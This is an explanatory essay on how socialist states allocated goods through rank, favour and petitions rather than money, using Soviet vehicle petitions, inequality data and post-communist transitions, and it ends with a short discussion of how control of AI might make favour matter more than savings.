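China's experience was similar. Yang wrote in 2002 that guanxi had become less useful for getting consumer goods but was flourishing in business, where entrepreneurs still needed officials to approve loans, land and permits.

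## What did closeness to the rulers bring?

People who lived by favours needed something to trade. Senior Party officials needed less to trade, because their posts came with good food, medical care and a large flat. Other people and organisations could still write to the leadership with requests. Several hundred of these requests from 1933 survive in the archives, along with the answers.

### What came with a post

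Every Party committee, from the Central Committee in Moscow down to the districts, kept its own *nomenklatura* list of posts. In Soviet Estonia, the republic's central committee listed some 1,500 to 2,000 posts, according to Liivik (2020), in *The Elite and Their Privileges in the Soviet Union*. Privileges increased sharply with rank. Only about a dozen Estonian officials received the *kremlyovka*, a special food parcel for which they paid a symbolic price.

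A larger group could use closed shops, which sold imported goods in the big cities and the republics' capitals. In Tallinn, senior officials went to the Republican 4th Hospital, which people called the Party Hospital, and some could bring their families. These officials liked the solid flats built before the war and usually got more space than the housing norms allowed. Free holiday vouchers covered their travel, rooms and meals. One department of the republic's government stocked the closed shops and assigned plots for dachas, or summer cottages. Everyone else applied to the trade union for a flat, a car permit or a holiday, and waited for years.

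These officials were not especially rich on paper. Liivik notes that managers' basic wages were not much above those of ordinary workers, though bonuses could add a lot. Pensions differed more. According to a figure Liivik takes from Matthews's research, the highest grade of "personal pension" paid 2,000 rubles in 1956, when the average wage was 720. Matthews's *Privilege in the Soviet Union* (1978) pieced together how the elite lived from interviews with émigrés and little-known legal texts.

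Being on a list did not by itself make anyone privileged. Department heads in district offices and at the republic's central committee were both on lists, but those in the districts had far less. Top athletes, favoured writers, scientists and war veterans also enjoyed privileges. Some privileges were based on published law, and others were secret or unwritten. A third kind came from working near the goods, and Liivik includes shop staff, doctors and the officials who handled housing in this group.

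The car was the most visible privilege. Before the war, private buyers got only about 1 percent of the cars the state distributed. *Appealing for a Car* explains that even the cars officials used for private trips belonged to the state. An official who lost the post therefore stood to lose the car as well. Other people resented these officials, and Gatejel quotes complaints from the 1930s about a "new bourgeoisie" driving around in cars and wasting petrol on weekends at the dacha. During Stalin's purges the press accused fallen officials of luxurious living, although the state had supplied the luxuries.

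In 1968 the Romanian leadership tried a cheaper arrangement, cutting the official car pools, stopping nearly all functionaries from using service cars privately and telling them to buy their own. Functionaries still got cars ahead of other people.

### Rations by rank

In the early 1930s the state also rationed food unequally among ordinary workers. Forced industrialisation had disrupted the market, so the state took over distribution and gave priority to industry. Osokina (1998), in *Une hiérarchie de la pauvreté*, called the rationing of 1931 to 1935 a hierarchy of poverty. A worker's ration depended on where they lived and how important Moscow considered their workplace. From the spring of 1932 the central authorities guaranteed bread only to consumers on the top two supply lists. Most country people had no ration card, while the highest Party and military officials could get almost any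 food they wanted.

A rule gave workers at priority factories better rations, so they did not need to know anyone in Moscow. Trucks and cars were different because people could ask for them personally.

### Writing to Molotov for a truck

Vyacheslav Molotov headed the Soviet government in the 1930s, and he and two deputies decided who got the country's new vehicles. They allocated most of them through quarterly plans to about two dozen large customers, such as ministries and regional authorities. Anyone else could write to the government, or to Molotov personally, and ask for a vehicle from a special reserve or from somebody else's quota.

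Lazarev and Gregory (2003), in *Commissars and cars*, collected 557 of these petitions from 1933, which is 92 percent of the surviving civilian requests for that year. Most came from organisations, and they asked for trucks as well as cars. About 70 percent got nothing, 16 percent got some of what they had asked for, and 14 percent got everything. (The paper's detailed count of refusals is slightly lower, at 381, or 68 percent.)

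Some requests had odd results. The Young Communists of Poltava, in Ukraine, sent a delegation to Moscow that spent two weeks looking for support. It met one of Molotov's deputies, left with a promise that the commission would consider the request, and got nothing. The Moscow news agency TASS was also refused at first. A month later its director wrote to the other deputy, "There were no autos earlier; now they are available", and TASS got its vehicles. The government of Chuvashia asked for ten trucks and received twenty cars, as a reward for economic achievements.

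### Two reasons to give someone a truck

Lazarev and Gregory compared two explanations of how the commission allocated trucks. In the first, which they call economic planning, the ruler sends trucks where they will add most to output. In the second, political gift exchange, the ruler gives trucks to people whose loyalty is worth having and expects their support in return.

Both models have the same mathematical form. Say a petitioner asks for R vehicles and receives V. The ruler's payoff from that petitioner is

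payoff = W × (V / R)^θ

where W is the petitioner's weight and θ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further vehicles lose their value to the ruler. The ruler divides a fixed stock of vehicles so as to make the sum of these payoffs as large as possible, which gives

log V = constant + [1 / (1 − θ)] × log W − [θ / (1 − θ)] × log R

Petitioners with more weight get more vehicles. If two petitioners have equal weight, the one who asks for more gets slightly fewer, because each vehicle meets a smaller share of a larger request.

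The models differ only in what gives a petitioner weight (W). Under economic planning, W depends on the output the petitioner could produce and the priority of the industry. Under gift exchange, it depends on political importance and ties to the leadership. Lazarev and Gregory could therefore test the models by checking which features of a petition were associated with success.

| Feature of the petition | Expected under economic planning | Expected under gift exchange | Result |
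|---|---|---|---|
| Backing from a top leader | Helps | Helps a lot | Helped a lot |
| Famous petitioner | No effect | Helps a lot | Helped a lot |
| Signed in the petitioner's own name | Hurts | Helps | Helped a lot |
| Moscow address | Hurts | Helps | Helped a little |
| Support from planners | Helps a lot | No effect | No significant effect |
| Economic argument | Helps | No effect | Hurt a little |
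| Claim of a right to buy, or of funds to pay | Helps | No effect | Hurt |
| Pledge of loyalty | No effect | May help | Hurt |

A signature mattered because people who signed in their own name, not just for their organisation, probably knew the decision-maker. The commission favoured both informal letters and Moscow addresses, whereas a strict planner would have marked them down, since the capital already had more than a hundred small garages full of underused vehicles.

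The best-connected petitioners had a clear advantage in getting vehicles, according to the paper's totals. Of the 21 petitions that came from celebrities or had a top leader's backing, 19 succeeded (90 percent), compared with only 157 of the other 536 (29 percent).

Some of the results are weaker than the table suggests. The penalty for making an economic argument is weakly significant in two of the three versions of the analysis and not significant in the third. The evidence for an advantage from living in Moscow is about as weak, and the advantage fades when the 21 favourites are left out, so part of it probably came from being famous or knowing a leader.

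The models also predict individual outcomes poorly. Always guessing "refused" would have been right in 68 percent of cases, and the three versions of the model were right in 67 to 73 percent. Connections could still have mattered a great deal to the few petitioners who had them. Among those without connections, the models identified most of the refusals but only about half the successes. Lazarev and Gregory liken the process to a lottery with preselected participants. A petitioner had to be acceptable to enter, and after that the outcome was largely luck, unless someone powerful stepped in.

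### Why a ruler might resist rules

Knowing a leader helped, as one would expect. More surprisingly, people did worse when they claimed a right to a vehicle or showed that they could pay, even though a 1933 government decree had said only buyers with money could apply.

Lazarev and Gregory argue that the ruler did not want to be bound by rules. If a rule entitles a factory to a truck, its director has no reason to thank Molotov for it. But if Molotov could have refused, the truck is a personal gift, and the director may feel obliged to support him in return. Petitioners who quoted the rules treated the vehicle as something owed to them and revealed that they were not among the loyal clients. On this view, even a pledge of loyalty could count against a petitioner, since someone on good terms with the leadership would hardly need to write one.

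The same reasoning could explain why so many successes looked random. Petitioners could not see how the commission decided, so they might mistake a lucky success for a deliberate favour, and the hope of such a favour gave others a reason to keep asking and stay on good terms. The size of the gift would matter less than getting one. Lazarev and Gregory put θ at roughly 0.1, which means that giving a petitioner half of what they asked for earns the ruler about 93 percent of the payoff from giving all of it. The estimate of θ is rough, because in two of the three versions the size of the request had no statistically significant effect.

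Lazarev and Gregory also suggest that the ruler was competing with factories that traded with one another. By 1933 Stalin had no serious political rival, but this trade continued despite constant inspections. A director who could buy a truck from another factory did not need to get one from Molotov. When the leadership was the main source of trucks, directors had to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody was checking up on them.

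### Simpler explanations

The commission may just have been overloaded. Its staff consisted of two secretaries and a transport adviser named Gorbachev, probably no relation to the later Soviet leader. Gorbachev skimmed most petitions, underlined the name and the number of vehicles, and sorted them into categories. Petitioners' careful calculations about output often never reached the people who decided. Molotov, who personally reviewed about 50 of the orders, read more attentively but could not keep track of the details. Gregory and Harrison found the same habits across the Stalin-era economy, where officials improvised decisions from intuition, precedent and common sense, and passed even trivial questions to their superiors.

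Officials' overload explains well why economic arguments did not help. A tired official would also find it easier to recognise a famous name than to judge a calculation of freight costs. But overload does not explain why claiming a right to buy hurt an applicant's chances.

That could have a different cause. Petitioners who claimed a right to vehicles often cited an earlier decision in their favour that nobody had carried out. Officials had already passed them over once, perhaps because they had little influence. Well-connected organisations may not have needed to quote old decisions, so quoting one may have been a sign of little influence rather than the cause of the refusal. The data do not show whether this or a dislike of rules explains the refusals.

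Heavy industry got 17.9 percent of the vehicles in the plans but only 1.1 percent of those given out on petition, while the Party got 0.9 percent of the planned vehicles and 12.5 percent of those given out on petition. Powerful ministries seldom petitioned, because they kept their own reserves. The leadership may have met the economy's main needs through the plans and used what was left for politics. If so, the petitions show how it distributed the remaining vehicles, and may be a poor guide to how it allocated those in the plans.

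Lazarev and Gregory think that the planned channel had the same political bias, but they lacked the data to test this. Their earlier article, *The wheels of a command economy* (2002), shows that the channel was disorderly. Decrees overturned the quarterly plans, wholesalers kept vehicles for themselves or sent them to other customers, and people traded used vehicles on grey markets. All of this could happen without anyone allocating vehicles to secure loyalty.

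The petitions are good evidence for the narrower conclusion that where a few people could hand out scarce vehicles as they liked, their acquaintances and the famous did far better than others. It is plausible that rulers avoid rules because allocating goods by rule earns them no gratitude, but Lazarev and Gregory have no record of what the recipients did in return.

### Did goods buy loyalty?

East Germany offers a partial test because its rulers suddenly learned where their opponents lived. In June 1953, around 700,000 people joined protests across the country, which the Soviet army put down. In *Carrots and Sticks*, Mohr (2023) compared 197 small towns that had protests with 710 that did not. Before 1953, the two groups gained new flats at almost the same rate. Afterwards, the protest towns gained about 0.9 more flats per 1,000 inhabitants each year than the others, or roughly a third of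 average construction. The government also stationed more troops near the protest towns.

When East Germans could vote freely in 1990, the former ruling party lost less support in towns where more flats had been built. The extra troops made no difference. This fits the idea that providing goods can win support, even decades later, though towns that got more housing may have differed in other ways. Food may have followed a different pattern, since an earlier study that Mohr cites found no link between protests and later food supplies.

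Molotov's commission favoured its friends, whereas the East German government built for towns that had rebelled. A ruler could have reasons to do both, since friends can be useful and opponents dangerous. The East German result also counts against the strongest version of the argument about gratitude, because the party seems to have kept more of its support where it built new flats, even though the families there had received no personal gift from a leader.

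### Letters from citizens

By the 1960s ordinary people were writing to the authorities to ask for cars of their own. East Germans had gained a legal right to complain to state bodies in the 1950s, and they used it mostly to complain about housing and shortages. The Party leadership in the Leipzig district received 1,154 new petitions and 199 repeat petitions in 1980, according to a report reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *The Right of Complaint (1980)*.

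In East Germany, the timing of a petition could matter a good deal. Elections offered no real choice, but the government still wanted them to go smoothly. Lueders (2021), in *Electoral Responsiveness in Closed Autocracies*, found that the government answered petitions up to 31 percent faster before an election, and that petitions were 64 percent more likely to succeed then.

Petitions also helped. In *Do Autocrats Respond to Citizen Demands?*, Hilbig, Lueders and Riaz found that after East Germany launched its largest construction programme in 1971, it built more housing in regions that had sent more petitions. This was fairer than Molotov's reserve in one respect, since a region could gain even if nobody there had connections, but regions where people suffered without petitioning presumably lost out.

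These studies measured petitions in general or petitions about housing, so what worked for cars is less certain. Organisations had asked for vehicles out of turn since the 1930s, and after the war they also did so for their members and employees, so it helped to have an employer or a union willing to write. In Poland, ministries gave out coupons that let the holder skip the waiting list. Eltaher, in *The Socialist Car*, a popular history, describes two people who got one. A film director wrote that he was used to driving a Wartburg and would prefer to keep to that make. A survivor of Auschwitz made a "humble request" and described eight months of hiding in the forests after escaping. The director's standing and the survivor's suffering may both have helped, but we don't know from these two cases how many similar requests failed.

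In *Appealing for a Car*, Gatejel argues that people increasingly asked for cars as something they were owed, which weakened the old culture of favours and privilege and contributed to late socialism's loss of legitimacy. The state could expect little thanks for delivering a car that people thought it owed them, and a lot of anger when the car was late.

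## Did less use of money make these societies more equal?

Money incomes in the planned economies were fairly even. People who felt that the state owed them a car often earned about as much as their neighbours. Access to goods was less even, and income statistics mostly don't measure it.

### Measured incomes

In *From Soviets to Oligarchs* (2017), Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman combined tsarist tax projections, Soviet surveys and recent tax data to estimate what share of Russia's income went to the people with the highest incomes.

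| Share of all income | 1905 | Soviet period | Recent decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 percent | 45–50% | 20–25% | 45–50% |
| Top 1 percent | just under 20% | 4–5% | 20–25% |

Someone in the Soviet top 1 percent had four or five times the average income, while someone in Russia's top 1 percent today has twenty times or more. The 1905 figures are the least reliable because they come from officials' forecasts for an income tax that the tsar's government never introduced.

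Comparisons between countries usually rely on the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. One way to read it is to imagine picking two people at random and noting the gap between their incomes:

Gini = average gap between two random people ÷ (2 × average income)

The Gini coefficient measures income inequality. A Gini of 0.25 means that if the average income is 100 rubles, the incomes of two randomly chosen people differ by 50 rubles on average. In the mid-1980s, the Gini for income per household member averaged 0.23 in Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Russia, and 0.30 in sixteen Western countries. Finland and Sweden were about as equal as the four socialist countries, while the United States, at 0.37, was much less equal.

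Earlier researchers had found a smaller gap. In 1984 the economist Abram Bergson reviewed evidence mainly from the 1970s and concluded that Soviet incomes were more equal than American ones, though by less than people sometimes imagined. The result also depends on the measure. Hungary in the 1980s was clearly more equal than Britain if the richest and poorest tenths are compared by income per person, but slightly less equal if they are compared by total household income, the measure Western statisticians often used.

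The low inequality was probably not just inherited from before socialism. *Income Inequality in Eastern Europe* (2024) finds that Czechoslovakia was much more unequal than Bulgaria before 1945, but that both had similarly low inequality under socialism.

But the greater equality had little to do with using less money. One cause was that hardly anyone received dividends, rent or profits. The economist Frederic Pryor estimated in 1973 that property income added three to six points to the Gini coefficient of a rich capitalist country (a point is 0.01). But he put the whole gap between otherwise similar countries in East and West at ten points or more. Open unemployment was also rare, and most women had jobs. Pay was not always more equal than in the West. In the 1980s a Soviet worker at the ninetieth percentile of pay earned 3.1 to 3.4 times as much as one at the tenth. The British ratio averaged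 3.2 over the 1970s and 1980s.

Welfare payments did less to reduce inequality than one might expect. In *Cash Social Transfers, Direct Taxes, and Income Distribution in Late Socialism*, Milanovic (1993) found that rich and poor people in Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland received almost equal amounts per head in pensions and allowances. In Britain and the United States, most money of this kind went to people with low incomes.

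None of these figures properly measures privilege. Earnings statistics in the Soviet bloc typically left out full-time employees of the Communist Party. The Soviet household survey chose families through their workplaces, included too many from heavy industry and too few pensioners, and kept the same families indefinitely. Even an accurate survey would have counted a ruble the same whether its owner could spend it in a closed shop or only in an ordinary one with empty shelves.

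### Adding the privileges

In 1984 the French economist Christian Morrisson tried to correct for this by adding a rough value for the elite's privileges to incomes in the socialist countries. The table shows his results, which mostly use data from the early or mid-1970s, beside money incomes from the mid-1980s.

| Country | Gini, money incomes, mid-1980s | Gini from Morrisson, 1970s |
|---|---|---|
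| Czechoslovakia | 0.20 | 0.22 (with privileges) |
| Hungary | 0.21 | 0.24 (with privileges) |
| Soviet Union (Russia only in the 1980s) | 0.24 | 0.31 (with privileges) |
| Poland | 0.25 | 0.31 (with privileges) |
| Sweden | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Britain | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Canada | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| United States | 0.37 | 0.34 |

By Morrisson's figures, the Soviet Union was about as unequal as Canada. The difference between the two columns may reflect different years and surveys as well as privilege, as the British figures show. Morrisson also did not adjust for the company cars and expense accounts of Western executives. Milanovic complains that Morrisson relied on dubious extrapolations for Yugoslavia and Bulgaria, apparently unaware that both countries had income surveys.

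A simple calculation shows how large the privileges would have to be to move the Gini this much. Suppose they all go, in equal amounts, to the best-paid fraction *p* of the population, and make up a share *s* of all income once they are counted. Then

new Gini = (1 − s) × old Gini + s × (1 − p)

In a society where the Gini for money income is 0.25 and the top 1 percent receive 4.5 percent of that income, as in the Soviet Union, counting privileges worth as much as their pay would raise the Gini to 0.28. If the privileges were worth twice their pay, it would rise to 0.31.

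Matthews counted a smaller group as elite, the roughly 0.2 percent of Soviet employees who earned at least three times the average wage. If each of them received benefits worth ten average incomes, they would live better than almost everyone else in the country, but the Gini would rise only from 0.25 to about 0.265. A country can therefore have a Gini similar to Scandinavia's even when a few thousand families live far better than everyone else.

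Money incomes left out subsidies as well as privileges. The state subsidised bread, rent and heating, and poorer people generally gained more from this in proportion to their incomes. The World Bank's *Income, Inequality, and Poverty during the Transition*, also by Milanovic, argues that the effects of subsidies and privileges on inequality roughly offset each other. Studies of East Germany that added both to money incomes found no change in the Gini. With everything included, socialist countries other than Yugoslavia had Ginis of about 0.23 to 0.26, slightly above the Nordic countries and well below most others in the West. Milanovic quotes the economic historian Henry Phelps Brown, who had reached a similar view: "Allowance for 'perks' reduces the contrast, but is unlikely to remove it."

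Henderson, McNab and Rózsás (2005), in *The Hidden Inequality in Socialism*, think Milanovic is far too kind when he remarks that the Party leaders' secret holiday homes were less comfortable than an average Holiday Inn. In the early 1970s about half of Soviet housing had no running water or plumbing, so a room with its own bathroom was a luxury. They add that ordinary patients tipped nurses to get clean sheets while well-connected ones paid nothing, and that permission to travel abroad was worth a great deal to people who could not otherwise leave.

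They are right about the Holiday Inn, because the value of a privilege depends on what the people around its owner have to do without. They also make a larger claim, that hidden inequality under socialism was as great as the inequality surveys later found in Russia and Ukraine, but they support it with examples and give no estimate. They say the old surveys were biased in an unknown direction, and they concede that ordinary workers who kept out of trouble could get holiday places too, which would spread the benefit more widely. Novokmet and colleagues say they cannot quantify what the elite got in kind, though they suspect the Soviet top 1 percent still lived less lavishly than their counterparts before 1917 or after 1991.

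### A new class?

Critics from inside the system focused more on what officials controlled than on how well they lived. Milovan Djilas, a vice-president of Yugoslavia before he broke with its leadership, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that owning something means deciding how people use it and who enjoys the proceeds. Communist officials decided both for nationalised property, so in his view they owned it collectively, whatever the constitution said. Mikhail Voslensky, a Soviet historian who had moved to the West, made a similar argument about the Soviet Union in *Nomenklatura* (1980). He put the nomenklatura at about 750,000 people, or some three million with their families, who together made up little more than 1 percent of the population. He argued that the nomenklatura got its property through its power, unlike capitalists, whose power comes from what they own.

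This is consistent with Milanovic's figures. A minister who can choose which province gets a thousand trucks has great power even if the minister's own flat is modest, and surveys of household income don't measure that power.

The claim that officials formed a class is harder to defend if members of a class must be able to keep what they have. An official could not sell his post or leave it to a son, and if he lost it, he also lost the car and access to the closed shop. Bergson, in a passage reprinted by the blog Nintil, asked why the Soviet state did not pay its elite more and let them buy what they wanted. He suggested that high salaries would have been conspicuous, that money is useful only if the shops have something to sell, and that privileges kept reminding people that they depended on the favour of whoever granted them. The World Bank book makes the same point about wealth, which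 gives its owner some independence. A house that comes with the job does not, because the state can take it back.

This puts the officials in an odd position. They were gatekeepers for everybody below them and petitioners to everybody above.

Their children still did well. Bergson cites figures in which families of the elite and of highly skilled staff such as engineers made up about 14 percent of the population, while their children took 31 to 51 percent of university places, depending on the university. Party connections could help with admission, and Henderson and colleagues describe people joining the Young Communists to get into a good school. But studies of Hungary and Poland found that children from the top social group were almost four times as likely as the average person to get an academic secondary or higher qualification, close to the pattern in Western Europe. Educated parents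 help their children under most systems, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the advantage came from the Party. Bergson thought that status passed from parents to children less often in the Soviet Union than in the West.

Leon Trotsky, writing in exile in 1936, predicted that the officials would sooner or later try to turn their positions into property, because a privilege they could not leave to their children was worth only half as much.

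### Who got the new flats in Hungary

Housing offers a better test of whether allocation without money favoured people who were already better off, because researchers could see who lived where. *The Effect of Housing on Social Inequality* (Daniel, 1984) reports that Hungary had 3.5 million dwellings for 10.7 million people in 1980. There were 157 people for every 100 rooms, and more than a third of the dwellings had no conveniences.

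In 1968 the sociologists Iván Szelényi and György Konrád surveyed households in two provincial cities, Pécs and Szeged. They compared people's occupations and incomes with the kind of home they had and how they had got it. The best homes were new flats that the state built and rented out at very low rates. Szelényi reported in *Urban Inequalities under State Socialism* (1983) that officials, professionals and other educated staff were much more likely to have one of these flats. Manual workers more often had to build or buy their own house, using savings, a loan and the unpaid labour of relatives.

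The effect on living standards could be large. In an invented example, an engineer earns 3,000 forints a month and a bricklayer 2,000, and they live in homes of equal quality that cost 1,000 forints a month to provide. The engineer rents from the state for 200 and has 2,800 left, while the bricklayer pays the full cost and has 1,000 left. The engineer earns 50% more than the bricklayer but has nearly three times as much to spend after housing, and an income survey would record only the difference in pay.

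Szelényi attributed this mainly to the way the state allocated housing, rather than to bribery or friends in the housing office. Wages were too low to cover the real cost of a home, because the state meant to provide homes separately. When there were too few, the authorities gave them to the people they most wanted to reward or keep. Those people tended to be better paid already, so the inequality could arise without anyone breaking a rule. Szelényi concluded, to the surprise of many Western readers at the time, that in a country where the state's allocation was the main source of inequality, more of a market could make people more equal by helping workers who could sell their labour or produce outside the state sector.

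In the Soviet Union, by contrast, an analysis of families who had emigrated from Soviet cities in the 1970s found that cheap rents had made them more equal. This is probably because the state owned almost 90 percent of the housing in Moscow and Leningrad, so most families there got some subsidy, even if some got a better flat. In Hungary, owners occupied about three quarters of all homes by the end of the socialist period, and only a minority of families had a cheap state flat. Later estimates for Hungary, for the 1970s and for 1989, also found that housing subsidies increased inequality.

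This kind of subsidy makes people more equal when nearly everyone receives it, but can make them less equal when it is scarce and officials choose who gets it. Villagers in particular tended to miss out. Henderson and colleagues add that some commuters from villages illegally sublet rooms from city tenants, so people without a subsidy paid rent to people who had one.

### The workplace in urban China

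In Chinese cities, the employer usually controlled access to goods and services. A state work unit, or *danwei*, could provide a flat, medical care, a pension, a nursery place and coupons for scarce goods such as bicycles. Soviet enterprises provided some of these too, but from the mid-1950s Soviet workers could quit and look for a better employer. In China, labour bureaus assigned people to jobs, and even in the 1980s almost nobody could change employer without official consent, so people often stayed in their first job until they retired.

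In *Communist Neo-Traditionalism* (1986), the sociologist Andrew Walder drew on interviews with eighty people who had left China for Hong Kong. Workers depended on the factory for things they could not buy, and on their supervisor and Party branch for a good report. Activists who supported the Party in meetings and campaigns could expect favourable treatment in promotions, housing and other benefits. Walder distinguished this from ordinary favouritism because the Party rewarded loyalty openly, as a matter of policy. Other workers cultivated their supervisors privately, with gifts and small services. People who had emigrated may have had more grievances than those who stayed, but Walder mainly asked them how factories worked, which they were well placed to know.

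In 1986 Walder and colleagues surveyed about a thousand households in the city of Tianjin, which made it possible to compare workplaces. Employers that answered to a higher level of government tended to offer more housing and better benefits, since they had larger budgets and more freedom to spend them. Two people with the same skills and similar wages could therefore live quite differently because one worked for a higher-ranking employer. Employees could benefit from this administrative proximity without knowing anyone important themselves, as long as their factory's director did.

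Wages in these cities were fairly equal, but unequal benefits partly offset this. Benefits also made it riskier to displease a boss than in a market economy, because a Chinese worker who lost a job could lose housing and medical care as well as income.

### Two attempts to do without money

Every country discussed so far kept money and limited what it could buy. Two governments went much further.

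Soviet Russia came close to a moneyless economy during the civil war, under what historians call War Communism (1918–1921). The government took grain from peasants by force, nationalised industry and banned most private trade. It also printed so much money that the ruble became almost worthless. By the winter of 1920–21 it was supplying free rations, housing and postal services to many workers and state employees. Some Bolsheviks welcomed this as the arrival of communism, while others saw it as a response to an emergency. Historians still disagree about how much of it the leadership had planned.

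The Commissariat of Food controlled the grain, and town authorities in Petrograd and Moscow sorted residents into ration categories, with workers in heavy manual jobs at the top and the former bourgeoisie at the bottom. Special rations soon multiplied for soldiers, important factories, scholars and officials, and people tried hard to get into a higher category. Pay had become more equal in the meantime, but wages matter less than ration categories when money buys little. An expert earned about twenty times a worker's wage under the tsar and at most five times as much in the early Soviet years, according to *Equality*, a book chapter on the website Libcom.

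Even the top ration was seldom enough to live on. Townspeople got a large part of their food, by some estimates more than half, from "bagmen", who carried sacks of flour in from the countryside and bartered them for clothes, soap or furniture. Sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled in early 1921 and demanded, among other things, equal rations for all working people except those in unhealthy jobs. The government crushed the revolt, and in the same month it began to replace requisitioning with a tax and let peasants sell whatever they had left after paying it.

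War caused much of the hunger. Fighting cut the cities off from the grain of Ukraine and Siberia and wrecked the railways. Seizing grain made the hunger worse, because peasants who expected to lose their surplus sowed less. The lack of usable money probably mattered less than the war or the seizures. It made ordinary trade clumsy, but barter continued, and the bagmen show that people could still find food if they had something to exchange.

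In Cambodia the Khmer Rouge closed off that escape too. After taking power in April 1975 they emptied the cities, abolished money and markets, and put almost everyone to work in agricultural cooperatives. The regime had banknotes printed but never used them. From about 1976 most people had to eat in communal kitchens, and in many places the cadres treated private cooking or gathering wild food as a crime.

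The leadership's 1976 plan set the daily ration at one and a half to three small cans of rice, depending on the kind of work a person did. Many people received much less, often a thin rice soup, because cadres sent rice to the state and hid shortfalls from their superiors. Cadres and soldiers generally ate better than the people they supervised. The regime also divided the population by political origin into "base people", who had lived in areas under Khmer Rouge control before the victory, and "new people", who had come from the cities. Base people tended to get better food and lighter treatment, and could hold minor posts in the cooperatives.

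The historian Ben Kiernan estimated that about 1.7 million of nearly 8 million Cambodians died in less than four years. The death rate was about 29 percent among new people and about 16 percent among base people. Execution, hunger, disease and overwork all contributed, so food alone does not explain the gap.

The absence of money does not explain most of these deaths. The Soviet famine of 1932–33 and the Chinese famine of 1959–61 killed millions in countries that used money. In those cases, as in Cambodia, officials took grain on the basis of false or impossible targets and punished people who objected or tried to leave. Cambodia had also just come out of a civil war and heavy American bombing. Israeli kibbutzim managed for decades with very little money among their members, who had joined freely and could leave.

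Cambodia's ban on money and trade took away people's safe alternatives to the official ration. While a Petrograd clerk with a bad ration card could sell a coat for flour, a Cambodian whom the kitchen chief disliked could try to barter hidden gold for rice, as some did, only at the risk of being killed for it. When one kitchen supplies all the food, the person who runs it has far more power than a Soviet butcher had. In both countries, rank and political category decided who ate, so neither became equal in food, the good that mattered most.

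### Did officials become rich when markets returned?

If officials' advantages depended entirely on their posts, markets should have ended those advantages. The sociologist Victor Nee predicted something close to this in *A Theory of Market Transition* (1989). Nee reasoned that once farmers can sell their own produce, they no longer need an official to allocate it, so power and income shift from the people who distribute goods to the people who make them. Nee tested this on a 1985 survey of 624 rural households near Xiamen, in south-eastern China, where families had recently begun to farm for themselves. Households with a current or former official had gained no clear income advantage from the reforms, while education and running a business helped more.

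Ákos Róna-Tas found nearly the reverse in Hungary. *The First Shall Be Last?* (1994) used surveys from around the end of communist rule. Former officials were more likely than others to go into private business, and their advantage was greatest in larger and more profitable firms. Róna-Tas suggested that the two findings belonged to different stages. While a communist state merely tolerates small private trade, officials have little reason to leave a good post to run a market stall. Once the state starts handing over whole enterprises, officials benefit from knowing how those enterprises work and who is selling them.

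Later studies mostly fit this. Yanjie Bian and John Logan (1996) compared incomes in Tianjin over time and found that Party members and people in well-placed work units kept their advantage as reform went on. In Russia, Olga Kryshtanovskaya and Stephen White (1996) traced the careers of the new elite and found that about 61 percent of leading businesspeople had come from the nomenklatura. That figure covers only people who reached the top of business, so it doesn't measure how many of the hundreds of thousands of other officials simply retired, as a good many did in Central Europe.

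Ordinary Party members also did better. *Did Inequality Increase in Transition?* (Henderson, McNab and Rozsas, 2008) cites a wage premium of 25 percent for former members between 1993 and 1999. But the Party had recruited ambitious and educated people, who might have earned more in any case. The sociologist Theodore Gerber (2000) argued that this selection explains most of the advantage in Russia.

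How much officials could take depended on what the state gave up and how fast. Chinese villages divided their land fairly evenly among households, which left little for local officials to take. Russia privatised most of its state enterprises within a few years, when inflation was very high and courts were weak. Novokmet and colleagues think this let small groups buy up privatisation vouchers cheaply and make very profitable deals with the government. The top 1 percent in Russia now receive 20 to 25 percent of all income, compared with 10 to 14 percent in Eastern Europe. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because foreigners own a large part of Eastern European industry and some of its profits go abroad. Many of the biggest Russian fortunes went to people who had held only junior posts or none, but who had contacts in the new government. Trotsky was right that some officials would turn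 office into property, but they needed access to the assets at the time the state gave them up.

Far more people kept old advantages through housing. From 1992, Russian tenants could take ownership of their state flats for free. A family that had got a large flat in central Moscow through rank, or through a telephone call to the housing commission, could now sell it or leave it to their children, while families still on the waiting list got nothing. People who had saved in rubles did worst of all, because prices rose nearly 5,000-fold between 1990 and 1996 and made a lifetime's savings almost worthless.

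## Would an AI economy distribute goods without money?

Some AI researchers expect savings to be of little use, as rubles were in the 1990s, once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Others think money will matter more than ever.

### Favour instead of savings

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now writes forecasts about AI, thinks saving up for life after AGI is a bad plan, for several reasons. One is that the economy might become more like a command economy, with less use for money. Another is that the people who control the AI could change who has the money. They might redistribute it to make society more equal, or they might make society less equal, so that favour with the leaders of the AI project mattered more than savings. AI servants, present throughout the economy and in contact with everybody,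 would then judge who was in favour.

That would be administrative proximity on a larger scale than in the Soviet Union. Molotov had never heard of most Soviet citizens, so he could not personally favour or disfavour them, but an AI system could assess everyone individually.

Kokotajlo does not predict that money will disappear, and part of the argument would hold in an ordinary market economy. If people become so rich that a planet costs what a house costs today, owning a second planet would add little to their lives. Money saved now would then be worth less to them, even if nobody took it away.

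*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed scenario of how a few people might come to control the AI made by OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, the president uses emergency powers to shut down five competitors' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's computing power for AI rises from 20 to 50 percent. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, including the president, must then approve any change to the AI's goals and principles. All the members can read the logs of what anyone asks the AI to do, partly because they fear that one of them might plot against the others.

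Parts of this economy are run by command. In special economic zones, AI systems phone every supplier to chase every input, a job that Soviet factories gave to a fixer called a tolkach. The systems also use cameras to guide workers through installing each machine. The Pentagon has first claim on the new robots.

People still use money in this ending. By 2029 the government pays a generous basic income, and people with the right AI investments have become billionaires or trillionaires. Manhattan penthouses are less affordable than ever for the average person. Money can buy nearly everything, but even the richest rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs" and cannot buy a place in it.

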